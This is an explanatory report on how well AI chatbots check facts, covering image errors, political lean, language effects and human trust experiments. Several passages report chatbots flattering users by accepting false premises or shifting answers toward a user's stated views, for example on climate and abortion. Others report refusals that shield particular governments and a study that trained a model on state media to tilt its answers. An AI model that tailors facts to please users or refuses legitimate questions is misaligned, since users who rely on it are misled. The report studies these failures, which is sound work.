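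A model may fail to recognise a picture it made. AFP (2025) reported in November that Gemini had called a protest photo genuine, although Gemini had created it. Google has since offered a partial solution, an invisible mark that its image generator adds to pictures. In NewsGuard's test, Gemini recognised all five of Google's own images, even without the visible watermark. The mark doesn't help with pictures from other companies' tools, as the Sora results show.

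Reverse image search doesn't help with a new photo that has no earlier copy online, and a chatbot may do better. The investigative group Bellingcat found that several ChatGPT models beat Google Lens at working out where pictures were taken. An expert can treat such an answer as a lead and check it, but other users may not be able to tell a good deduction from an invented one.

### When the question contains a mistake

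Language models tend to agree with what the user seems to believe, which is known as sycophancy. Fine-tuning is one likely cause, because it makes agreement more common if the people who rate a model's answers prefer ones that match their own views.

Web search can add to the problem. When a user asks why an event happened, the chatbot searches for explanations, and most pages that offer them assume that the event took place. Vykopal and colleagues also found that false assumptions can steer a chatbot's search. Suzgun and colleagues call this "retrieval-level sycophancy", and they measured how much damage a small mistake in a question can do.

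Researchers altered one fact in questions based on real BBC articles and put 100 of these to each of four models. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article's figure, 53%, came from a different organisation. A model scored a point only if it did not accept the altered fact, for instance by choosing "insufficient information to answer". On ordinary questions from the same days, the four models had answered 88% to 96% correctly.

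| Model | Correct answers to altered questions | Mistakes noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The multiple-choice format makes some models look worse than they would in conversation. Claude detected 78% of the mistakes but often still chose a wrong option. In an ordinary chat, its warning could have alerted the user, so the right-hand column is more informative for fact-checking. Even by that measure, the best model missed one mistake in five, and GPT-5 missed nearly two in three.

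An AI model wrote the altered questions to be subtle, so they may not resemble the mistakes people really make. Chatbots do better with larger falsehoods that others have already exposed, such as the monastery story in NPR's test. A search is much more likely to find a page that refutes a well-known lie than one that corrects a misattributed percentage.

GPT-5 does resist false claims when it already has the right answer. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, the 13 models overall abandoned a correct initial answer about 22% of the time. When given a conflicting figure, GPT-5 kept its correct answer 92% of the time, compared with 53% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two experiments differ in many ways, but together they suggest that GPT-5 is much easier to mislead about recent news, which it has to look up, than about facts from its training.

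The wording of a question also affects which sources a chatbot uses. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, examined how chatbots answered questions about the war in Ukraine. The more loaded the question, the more often the chatbots cited Russian state-attributed media. When a request sought to confirm a negative view of Ukraine, they cited these outlets in about a quarter of answers, according to GetAssist's *How AI Chatbots Spread Russian Propaganda in Ukraine War Coverage*. A citation isn't an endorsement, and someone who asks for hostile material will naturally get more hostile sources. But a user who doesn't realise that a question is loaded may take the answer as independent confirmation.

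### What has improved, and what persists in 2026

Chatbots have become much better at finding recent news. Suzgun and colleagues report that on an earlier test, which used weekly news quizzes, the best systems with web search scored about 60% in 2022 and a little over 80% in 2024. The best models in their own test scored about 95%. The two tests used different questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

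Newer models also keep more of their correct answers under pressure, but they are no better at judging sources. GPT-3.5 kept 58% of its correct answers, while GPT-5 kept 92%. The correlation between a site's reliability and its influence on the answer barely changed, from 0.026 to 0.032. Ashkinaze and colleagues found the same pattern across other pairs of older and newer models. They suggest that better reasoning helps a model detect implausible claims but doesn't supply knowledge about particular websites.

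Planted false stories still reached some chatbot answers in the summer of 2026. Euronews (2026) reported a test of five models with false stories from r-FBI, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of answers, but 16.6% of answers could have aided the propaganda. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. At least one of the models, GPT-4.1 Mini, was small and old, so the current versions of the main chatbots may do better.

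Full Fact's trial showed that image errors persist too. GPT-5's occasional use of reverse image search suggests that companies can reduce these errors by giving chatbots the tools that fact-checkers use. Those tools would help with old footage that has a new caption, but much less with a new AI-generated video of a real attack in the hours before anyone has investigated it.

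## Do the answers lean towards a party, a country or the user?

Chatbots' mistakes about pictures and fresh rumours need not favour anyone, but some of their answers are skewed towards one side.

### Four forms of skew

A chatbot's verdicts can be skewed if it calls one party's claims false more readily than another's. Counting the "false" verdicts for each party doesn't reveal this, since one party may make more false claims. A tester needs posts that someone else has already judged to see whether the chatbot makes more mistakes against one side than the other.

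The choice of facts can also be skewed. A chatbot might describe one politician's achievements and another's scandals without getting anything wrong. Testers detect this by comparing what it writes about similar subjects. For example, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) found that Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, describes nine in ten Republicans in more conservative terms than Wikipedia does.

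A chatbot can also lean by answering questions that embarrass one government and refusing those that embarrass another. Testers can measure this by asking matched questions about each government and counting the refusals. Scoring refusals as neutral answers would hide the skew.

Finally, answers can change depending on who is asking. Users can't see this because each sees only one version. To detect it, a tester has to ask the same question many times while randomly varying the information the chatbot is given about the user.

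### Left-wing on questionnaires, centrist on ballots

Most studies of political lean give language models questionnaires designed for people. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online test, and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center. All six gave answers left of centre on all three. On 1,540 Pew survey questions, their answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 57% to 63% of the time. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the figure was 75% to 82%.

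Newer models lean the same way. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that every model except one release of Grok scores on the left on both economic and social issues. GPT-5.6 was the furthest left when the post appeared. But the post notes that the questions are arbitrary, so the test's midpoint may not match any real country's political centre.

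*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares models' answers to general political questions with how they would vote on actual Swiss laws. First, 66 models answered the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates. Compared with 184 members of parliament who had answered the same questions, all the models fell into a narrow cluster left of centre. Chinese and Western models did not differ detectably.

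Barmettler then had flagship models vote on 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main test, each model read the government's short summary in German and could answer only yes or no. Google's Gemini refused 98% of the time, which left eight models. On the questionnaire, these models had agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats four percentage points more than with the centrist Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte more, by 22 points. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it would vote.

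Swiss left-wing parties tend to support change, so a model that rejects most proposals will often disagree with them even if it hasn't moved to the right. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on eight. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which looks more like caution than ideology.

Some models may also have learned the referendum results in training. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the majority in 47 of the 48 referendums. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement on votes held after a model's release, but there were few of these, only eight each for two of the models. Memorised results could also explain the centrist pattern if centrist parties are usually on the winning side, though Barmettler argues that they could not.

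A one-word vote is no more like an ordinary conversation than a questionnaire is, but there is some evidence that the lean also appears in longer answers. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes a study by Röttger and colleagues in which models wrote texts about debated issues and sided closely with US Democrats. It also describes a study by Ceron and colleagues, which found that the political material in models' English training data was mostly left-leaning.

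However, a single sentence about the user's politics can reverse the lean. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their questions with an added sentence in which the user identified as a conservative Republican. On the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, depending on the model. When the user identified as a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%. Measured by the distance between the models' answers and those of each party's supporters, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

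Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already assume a left-leaning questioner. When nobody had stated an identity, the models identified the answer Democrats prefer as the one the questioner wanted to hear 75% of the time. They usually described the questioner as a researcher, pollster or academic. But a model might expect others to want whatever answer it was going to give anyway. A model that already gives the answer Democrats prefer on three-quarters of the questions also has little room to move further left. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the lean depends on the user than that it comes from assuming a left-leaning one.

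None of this shows that chatbots check facts unfairly. A model could give answers that favour a higher minimum wage and still correctly report what economists have found about it.

### Why do both bots fault Republican posts more often?

The best evidence on factual verdicts comes from X, where Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that Grok and Perplexity were both more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. This could be because the bots are biased against Republicans, or because the Republican posts that people asked about were less accurate.

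Grok and Perplexity both show the pattern, which is weak evidence against bias. They come from different companies and attract users from different parties, but their models were trained on similar text and could lean the same way. Comparing the bots with human judges is more useful, especially if the judges are not all journalists or academics.

Community Notes shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 218,382 English-language notes that called posts misleading, written between January 2023 and June 2024. Of these, 60% were about Republicans' posts. Among the 19,569 notes that raters found helpful, 70% were about Republicans' posts, 2.3 times as many as were about Democrats' posts. When the researchers used only one method of estimating a user's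 party, the ratio fell to 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method.

Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394 than Republicans did, so posting volume probably does not explain why Republicans attracted more notes. The gap was also larger among the notes rated helpful, because raters approved 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts and 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. If the gap came from too many Democratic contributors targeting Republicans unfairly, it should have shrunk among these notes, since notes written out of partisan dislike should struggle to win approval from both sides.

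Contributors still choose which posts to write about. *Request a Note* (2025) studied 98,685 posts for which X users had requested a note, and found that contributors more often wrote about those by Republicans, although users had requested notes on more posts by Democrats. The totals therefore partly reflect contributors' choice of posts. The approval rates are less open to this objection because they compare only posts that already had a proposed note.

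Other human ratings show the same pattern. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* used PolitiFact's ratings to identify users who followed politicians and other prominent people with a record of false statements. These users were more likely to be conservative and to share news from lower-quality outlets, as rated by both fact-checkers and groups of ordinary people balanced by party. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that if one side shares more misinformation, even a neutral rule will penalise it more often.

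A chatbot that treats both parties alike can still call more of one party's posts false. Suppose that 30% of the Democratic posts people ask about are false and 45% of the Republican ones are, and that a bot is right 80% of the time for both parties. It will call 38% of the Democratic posts false (24% correctly and 14% wrongly) and 47% of the Republican posts (36% correctly and 11% wrongly). Its random errors shrink the gap between the parties from 15 points to nine.

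If the bot wrongly rejected 30% of true Republican posts instead of 20%, the share of Republican posts it called false would rise from 47% to 52.5%. Someone who saw only that figure couldn't tell whether the bot was unfair or more of the posts were false. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often it rejects true posts from each party and how often it accepts false ones. The 100 to 188 posts that fact-checkers rated for the Grok study are too few for a precise comparison.

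The bots, professional fact-checkers and politically mixed crowds all find a difference between the posts, so a real difference is more likely to be the main explanation, though the bots may exaggerate it. The notes cover an earlier period than the Grok study. They also cover all posts that attracted a note, whereas people choose which posts to ask a bot about.

### What changes with the person asking

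Users who ask a chatbot about politics often reveal their own views first. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested how six AI systems respond when users do this, using 7,500 scripted conversations. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza.

In most conversations, an imaginary user chatted for seven messages and revealed a randomly assigned view, such as strong opposition to abortion. The user then asked the main question and pressed twice for a direct answer. In a control group, the user asked the main question straight away. Each combination of system, subject and user had 50 conversations.

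Two AI models scored the answers from 0 to 10. For abortion, 0 meant it should always be illegal and 10 meant it should always be legal. An answer that only set out both sides counted as a refusal, so "refusing" here includes replies that many people would find useful. The table shows how the systems responded to users at the two extremes. Gemma is a model that Google lets others download and run, separate from its Gemini chatbot.

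| System | Took a position with strong liberals | Took a position with strong conservatives | Average score, strong liberals | Average score, strong conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76% | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26% | 16% | 8.2 | 0.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31% | 9% | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 24% | 14% | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 35% | too few answers | mixed |
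| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | none | none |

GPT adjusted its answers to every kind of user, but not equally. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while its answers to strong conservatives were, on average, a compromise. Grok adjusted its answers only towards conservatives. When it took a position with strong liberals, its answers were, on average, slightly on the restrictive side.

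Claude was skewed mainly in which users it took a position with. It took one in about a third of its answers to strong conservatives and almost never with anyone else. Some of those positions were liberal and others conservative. Claude would have looked balanced if its refusals to take a position had been counted as neutral.

Chatbots sometimes took sides before refusing to answer a direct question. DeepSeek and Mistral increasingly agreed with users as the users described their views on abortion, but declined to give a position when asked for one. When Grok was asked, it argued against strong liberals, telling them that abortion should be restricted.

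A system can behave differently from one disputed subject to another. On Catalan independence, GPT again followed the user's view. So did DeepSeek, which took a position in about two-thirds of its answers, far more often than on abortion. Claude refused nearly everyone. Grok leaned towards keeping Catalonia in Spain whoever was asking, and took a position about eleven times as often with strong unionists as with strong supporters of independence.

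All six systems agreed with users about pizza, which suggests that they can detect a user's opinion and that their restraint on politics comes from how companies trained or configured them.

Unlike questions about abortion and independence, the question of whether people are causing serious warming has a correct answer that a fact-checker could look up, and most systems gave nearly the same answer to every group of users. On a scale where 10 meant agreement with the scientific consensus that people are causing it, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral scored at least 9.8 with every group. Gemma's answers also stayed close to the consensus, but it took a position only about half the time when the user was a sceptic.

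Grok was the exception, scoring 9.6 when the user had revealed nothing but 6.8 with strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that people cause climate change but played down how serious it is. Between a fifth and a third, depending on how sceptical the user was, described the warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated. Agreement with the user explains only part of the drop, since Grok also scored lower, at 8.4, with users who strongly accepted the science.

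A smaller test on vaccine safety gave a similar result. Grok's score changed by nearly three points between the most sceptical and the most accepting user, or 0.7 points for each of the four steps between them. Gemma's answers changed almost as much, DeepSeek's changed less, and those of GPT, Claude and Mistral hardly changed. Only one AI model graded the answers in this test. All six systems condemned Nazism, even to users who had expressed sympathy for it.

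The climate and vaccine results matter more for fact-checking than the abortion results. They suggest that most systems won't abandon a well-established fact because a user doubts it, though at least one popular chatbot sometimes will. They are weaker evidence of how chatbots handle new rumours, on which there is no scientific consensus.

Some figures are based on few answers. In conversations where users had revealed a view, Claude took a position on abortion only 65 times and Grok 122 times. The two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the systems tested, but the main results held with either judge alone. Timoneda tested the commercial systems through their APIs, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

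### A change that an average would hide

Timoneda had run the abortion conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user pressed a second time, but then it moved towards the views of both liberals and conservatives. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservatives but no longer towards liberals. With strong liberals, its average fell from 4.7 on the first question to 3.9 on the last.

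If refusals are scored as 5, the two versions average 5.1 and 4.7 overall, so a test that reported only the average would have shown little change. The comparison relied on one AI judge, and it can't show whether the company intended the shift. It also can't be repeated, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

Outsiders could catch some changes sooner by saving a chatbot's answers and regularly asking the same questions again. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe a statistical test for this. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the old and new answers separately, and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles old and new answers together many times and repeats the measurement. If

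p = share of shuffles with a similarity as low as the real one, or lower

is below 0.05, the difference is unlikely to be chance.

Kröger and Barkett simulated changes to the system prompts of three models, adding religious or conspiratorial views, to see whether a test could detect the changes from the models' answers. The test correctly identified whether a prompt had changed in 95% to 100% of cases, and in all 50 comparisons in a trial based on a real Grok 4 system prompt. But it shows only that answers have changed, which could also happen after a harmless update. It can't show which way they moved or detect a lean that was there from the start.

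### The language of the question

A user's language can affect a chatbot's answers as much as their politics does. In the Swiss referendum study, GPT-5.4 voted the same way in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of proposals, while Mistral's model did so on only half. Mistral's model voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. It refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, however. The differences did not match the divide between German- and French-speaking voters, so Barmettler attributes them to how the models process each language.

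Refusals also vary by language. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh (2025) in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Russian speakers may have had the most use for the answers.

Governments can influence a chatbot's answers in a language without any contact with the company that makes it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) traces how this might happen in China. The study found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.6%, in a large public collection of training text closely matched material that the state had scripted or curated. The rate reached 24% among some groups of documents about political leaders and institutions. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from this material 3% to 10% of the time, a sign that they had learned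 from it.

The researchers then tested the effect of such text by training an open model, Llama 2, on additional documents from Chinese state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the training had had no effect. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

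This experiment shows that government-backed text can change a model through training, which the evidence on Russia's Pravda network had not shown. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the researchers deliberately trained it on the text. In a commercial model, the same text is mixed with far more material from elsewhere, and later training may counteract its effect.

As expected, commercial models tend to describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in both languages, without knowing which language each answer had come from, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The difference persisted when the team later repeated its audits with newer models.

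The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries where one language dominates, models' answers in the local language were more pro-government where the press was less free. Where the press was freest, answers in the local language differed little from those in English. These comparisons can't rule out other causes, such as real differences in what people in those countries think and write. Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were to governments, and a favourable answer can be true. Still, someone who uses a chatbot to avoid the slant of local media may find some of it in the answers.

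In English, Western chatbots seem fairly resistant to foreign propaganda. Huo reports that they usually debunked stories from Russia, China and Iran, and cited state-controlled or state-aligned outlets about as often as search engines linked to them. Some answers included warnings about these sources. For example, when a tester asked how many people had signed a petition for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

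Chinese chatbots were much worse than Western ones at debunking false pro-China claims. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports an August 2026 audit by NewsGuard in which seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time and ten Western chatbots failed 24% of the time. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

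The Chinese chatbots therefore did not necessarily repeat propaganda twice as often. But their refusals protect one government and leave its false claims unchallenged, which is clearly a skew even if every answer they give is accurate.

NewsGuard warns that the problem could spread as Western businesses adopt cheap Chinese models. A business that builds its own product on a Chinese model will inherit refusals that the model learned in training, but not those that come from filters in the Chinese company's app. Chinese models answered the Swiss questionnaire in much the same way as Western ones, so their skew may be limited to subjects that matter to the Chinese government.

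### The companies' own tests

Two developers have published tests of political balance. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 subjects, worded from liberal to conservative, and had a version of GPT-5 grade the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased). Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists the five faults covered by the test: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing opinions of its own, covering one side better than the other, and refusing unnecessarily. The list has no separate item for factual errors that favour one side.

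GPT-5 showed less political bias than OpenAI's earlier models. The Decoder reported that strongly liberal prompts drew more biased answers than conservative ones, but the difference seemed smaller in GPT-5 than in the earlier models. OpenAI also found political bias in fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses. That figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers, because most of what people ask ChatGPT isn't about politics.

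Anthropic wrote pairs of prompts that asked for help from opposing political positions, and tested whether models engaged with both equally well (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

A Claude model did the grading, so Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models' grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether such a pair counts as even-handed.

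Timoneda points out that both companies' tests use single messages and vary the slant of the prompt, so they can miss changes in a system's answers after it has learned about the user over several turns. GPT-5.5's answers on abortion differed by more than three points between strong liberals and strong conservatives who asked exactly the same question.

Even-handedness is also a poor standard for settled facts. A chatbot that argued equally well for and against the safety of vaccines could score well on a test of paired prompts, but it would misinform someone who asked it to check a vaccine rumour.

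## Do people believe chatbot fact-checks, and do they notice the errors?

In experiments, people have usually shifted their beliefs towards a chatbot's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Their beliefs therefore become more accurate when the chatbot is mostly right, but they notice only some of its mistakes.

### Doubting everything is not an improvement

A fact-check that lowers belief in a false claim may lower belief in true claims as well. To allow for this, researchers measure discernment, which is how much more people believe true claims than false ones:

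discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

Suppose people believe 70% of the true headlines they see and 40% of the false ones, so their discernment, the gap between the two, is 30 points. Some fact-checks make them warier, and they now believe 55% of the true headlines and 25% of the false ones. A researcher who had tested only false headlines would report a 15-point improvement. But discernment is still 30 points, because people are more suspicious of all headlines and no better at telling true from false.

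Whether the extra suspicion does harm depends on how many of the headlines are true. If half are true, these people judge 65% of all the headlines correctly both before and after the fact-checks. If 90% are true, the share they judge correctly falls from 69% to 57%.

Ordinary fact-checks can have this side effect. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information, but also made factual information seem less credible. They also cite a study by Pennycook and colleagues in which warning labels on some false headlines made unlabelled headlines seem more accurate, although nobody had verified them. A chatbot could in principle avoid both problems by confirming true claims as well as rejecting false ones, provided it recognises the true ones.

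### An early chatbot that rarely confirmed true news

In the first large experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested answers from ChatGPT 3.5, which was bad at checking facts and had no web search. They collected most of their data in March 2023, and companies have long since replaced that model.

A sample of 2,159 Americans saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw ChatGPT's answer to a question about each headline, and a third could click a button to reveal that answer. A fourth saw fact-checks written by people, each beginning with a verdict of true or false.

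ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. But it labeled only three of the 20 true headlines as true. It labeled four as false and gave uncertain answers on the other 13.

Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw ChatGPT's answers than in the control group. The uncertainty range ran from ten points lower to one point higher, so the difference could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, almost 16 of which came from stronger belief in true headlines.

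ChatGPT's answers did the most damage where they were wrong or vague. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines it gave an uncertain answer about rose by nine. These six headlines account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point fall in discernment, but they are a small basis for general conclusions, especially the two false ones.

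The comparison with human fact-checks also has two problems. DeVerna and colleagues added the human group a year later, at the request of reviewers, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the other groups. The human fact-checks also gave a clear and correct verdict on every headline, while ChatGPT did so on 21 of 40. The experiment therefore does not show that people distrust a correct verdict because it comes from a machine.

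The group with the button may have behaved more like real users. About half of them opened ChatGPT's answers for most headlines, and the rest for only a few. When ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, people who chose to see its answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. They may have looked up headlines they already found plausible and then kept their opinion, so this doesn't mean the correction backfired. Users on X also have to choose to ask Grok, and many who do seem to have already made up their minds.

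### Why a later experiment found a benefit

In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks by language models made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity.

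The two experiments probably got different results mainly because they used different chatbots. ChatGPT 3.5 left most true headlines unconfirmed, while the human fact-checks were so effective because they confirmed true headlines. Grok and Perplexity can search the web, and about half of Grok's clear verdicts on X are "true". People did become 11 points more willing to share the three true headlines that ChatGPT confirmed, but their belief in those headlines did not rise significantly, which fits this explanation less well.

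He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, found a clear benefit in a third experiment and suggest three reasons why DeVerna's team did not. DeVerna's team used an early ChatGPT with no web search and no instructions for checking facts, the headlines varied widely in age, and participants saw screenshots of ChatGPT's answers, so they couldn't ask it questions. The third experiment changed all three conditions at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

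### Wrong verdicts change minds too

The chatbot in that third experiment ran on GPT-5.1 with live web search. First, 705 American adults rated how much they trusted eight recent political headlines, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then discussed each headline with the chatbot and rated the headline again. The chatbot began its answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", and cited fact-checking sites where it could. It judged between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the version and the type of headline.

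The table shows the average change in trust. In the first study, participants used two versions of the chatbot with different political leanings. In the second, they chose one.

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, first study | True headlines, second study | False headlines, first study | False headlines, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.93 | +1.09 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
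| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it would have risen if the chatbot had confirmed it. Endorsing a false headline had a smaller effect, perhaps because some of these headlines seemed implausible whatever the chatbot said. On these figures, a chatbot that makes both errors equally often does more damage by discrediting true news than by endorsing false news.

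The same numbers give a rough idea of how accurate a chatbot has to be to help. Suppose it gives the right verdict on a share *a* of both true and false headlines, and never answers "Unverifiable". Using the first study's averages, the gap in trust between true and false headlines changes by

a × (0.93 + 0.78) − (1 − a) × (0.96 + 0.45) = 3.12a − 1.41

The change is positive whenever *a* is above about 45%. At 90% accuracy the gap widens by 1.4 points on the five-point scale, and at 60% it widens by less than half a point. This assumes people would react to each verdict as strongly as they did in the study, but they might stop listening to a chatbot that was wrong 40% of the time. The chatbots may also have made their mistakes on unusually difficult headlines.

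The effects may be smaller in real life. Participants rated the same headline twice within minutes, and no control group rated it twice without using the chatbot. Some may have changed their rating because they sensed that the researchers expected them to. Ratings taken immediately afterwards also don't show whether a change lasts.

In one experiment, ChatGPT 3.5's uncertain answers made people more likely to believe false headlines, but in the other, the label "Unverifiable" made people trust such headlines less. The wording could explain the difference. ChatGPT often wrote that "it is possible that" something had happened, which readers might take as mild support, while "Unverifiable" sounds more like a warning. But the label also reduced trust in true headlines in the first study, so a chatbot that admits its limits can still mislead people.

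### How often people catch a mistake

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, in which 80 online workers judged 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, and half were true. Participants were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and 74% with an explanation by ChatGPT. Judging a claim took them two and a half minutes with the passages and one minute with ChatGPT.

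The averages were similar, but people's accuracy depended much more on ChatGPT being right:

| Help given | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation did worse than those who had no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, which suggests that they didn't notice anything odd. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotes or reasoning were wrong.

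Participants rejected about a third of ChatGPT's wrong answers, but they also rejected 13% of its correct ones. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so they would have done slightly better by accepting every answer.

Si and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for both sides, or the explanation together with the passages. Each approach reduced reliance on wrong explanations, but neither made people more accurate than showing them the passages alone. Each version of the task had only 16 participants, and the model, GPT-3.5, is old.

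People still rely on wrong answers when they have a newer chatbot and can search the web. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three of the answers were wrong. For example, the chatbot said Asian elephants were the first non-primate animals to recognise themselves in a mirror, when the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. Participants could question the chatbot further, use another one or search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

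Whether people checked an answer depended more on their attitude to chatbots than on the answer. Some checked everything because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Others never saw a need to check. People who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong.

Consulting other AI tools was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web searching was not. This is weaker evidence against searching than it seems, because Yazan and colleagues chose the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer to each question. A quick search would therefore often have appeared to confirm the mistake. The chatbot was also wrong 50% of the time, much more often than most people would expect on everyday questions, so trusting it reduced participants' accuracy more than it usually would.

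Using a chatbot does not seem to teach people to spot falsehoods on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), which followed people over time, found that conversations with a chatbot lowered their belief in misinformation but did not lastingly improve their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

### Friendly answers and reassuring links

In an experiment by Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, people found false health information more credible when the chatbot giving it was more conversational. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and received false information in reply. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*,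 an article for Penn State.

Liao and Sundar attribute this to the conversational style, which makes people less likely to think of machines as mechanical and lacking human judgement. That belief normally makes people wary of what a machine tells them.

They also tested whether a way to verify the answer would restore some doubt. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a verification button before continuing, and others could click one if they wished, which nearly half did. The icon alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, perhaps partly because people who already have doubts are more likely to check.

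The assistant gave only false information, so any loss of trust counted as a success. The experiment therefore can't show whether the button would have helped people tell correct answers from false ones or would have made them doubt correct answers too.

The newer experiment by Yazan and colleagues included correct answers. Half the participants used a chatbot that added emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!", and the others used a neutral version with the same content. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the friendly version more often than with the neutral one. Participants rated even the neutral version as warm, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 5.7 for the friendly one, so the difference in tone was fairly small. The warmth of ordinary chatbots may therefore already make people somewhat more likely to agree with wrong answers.

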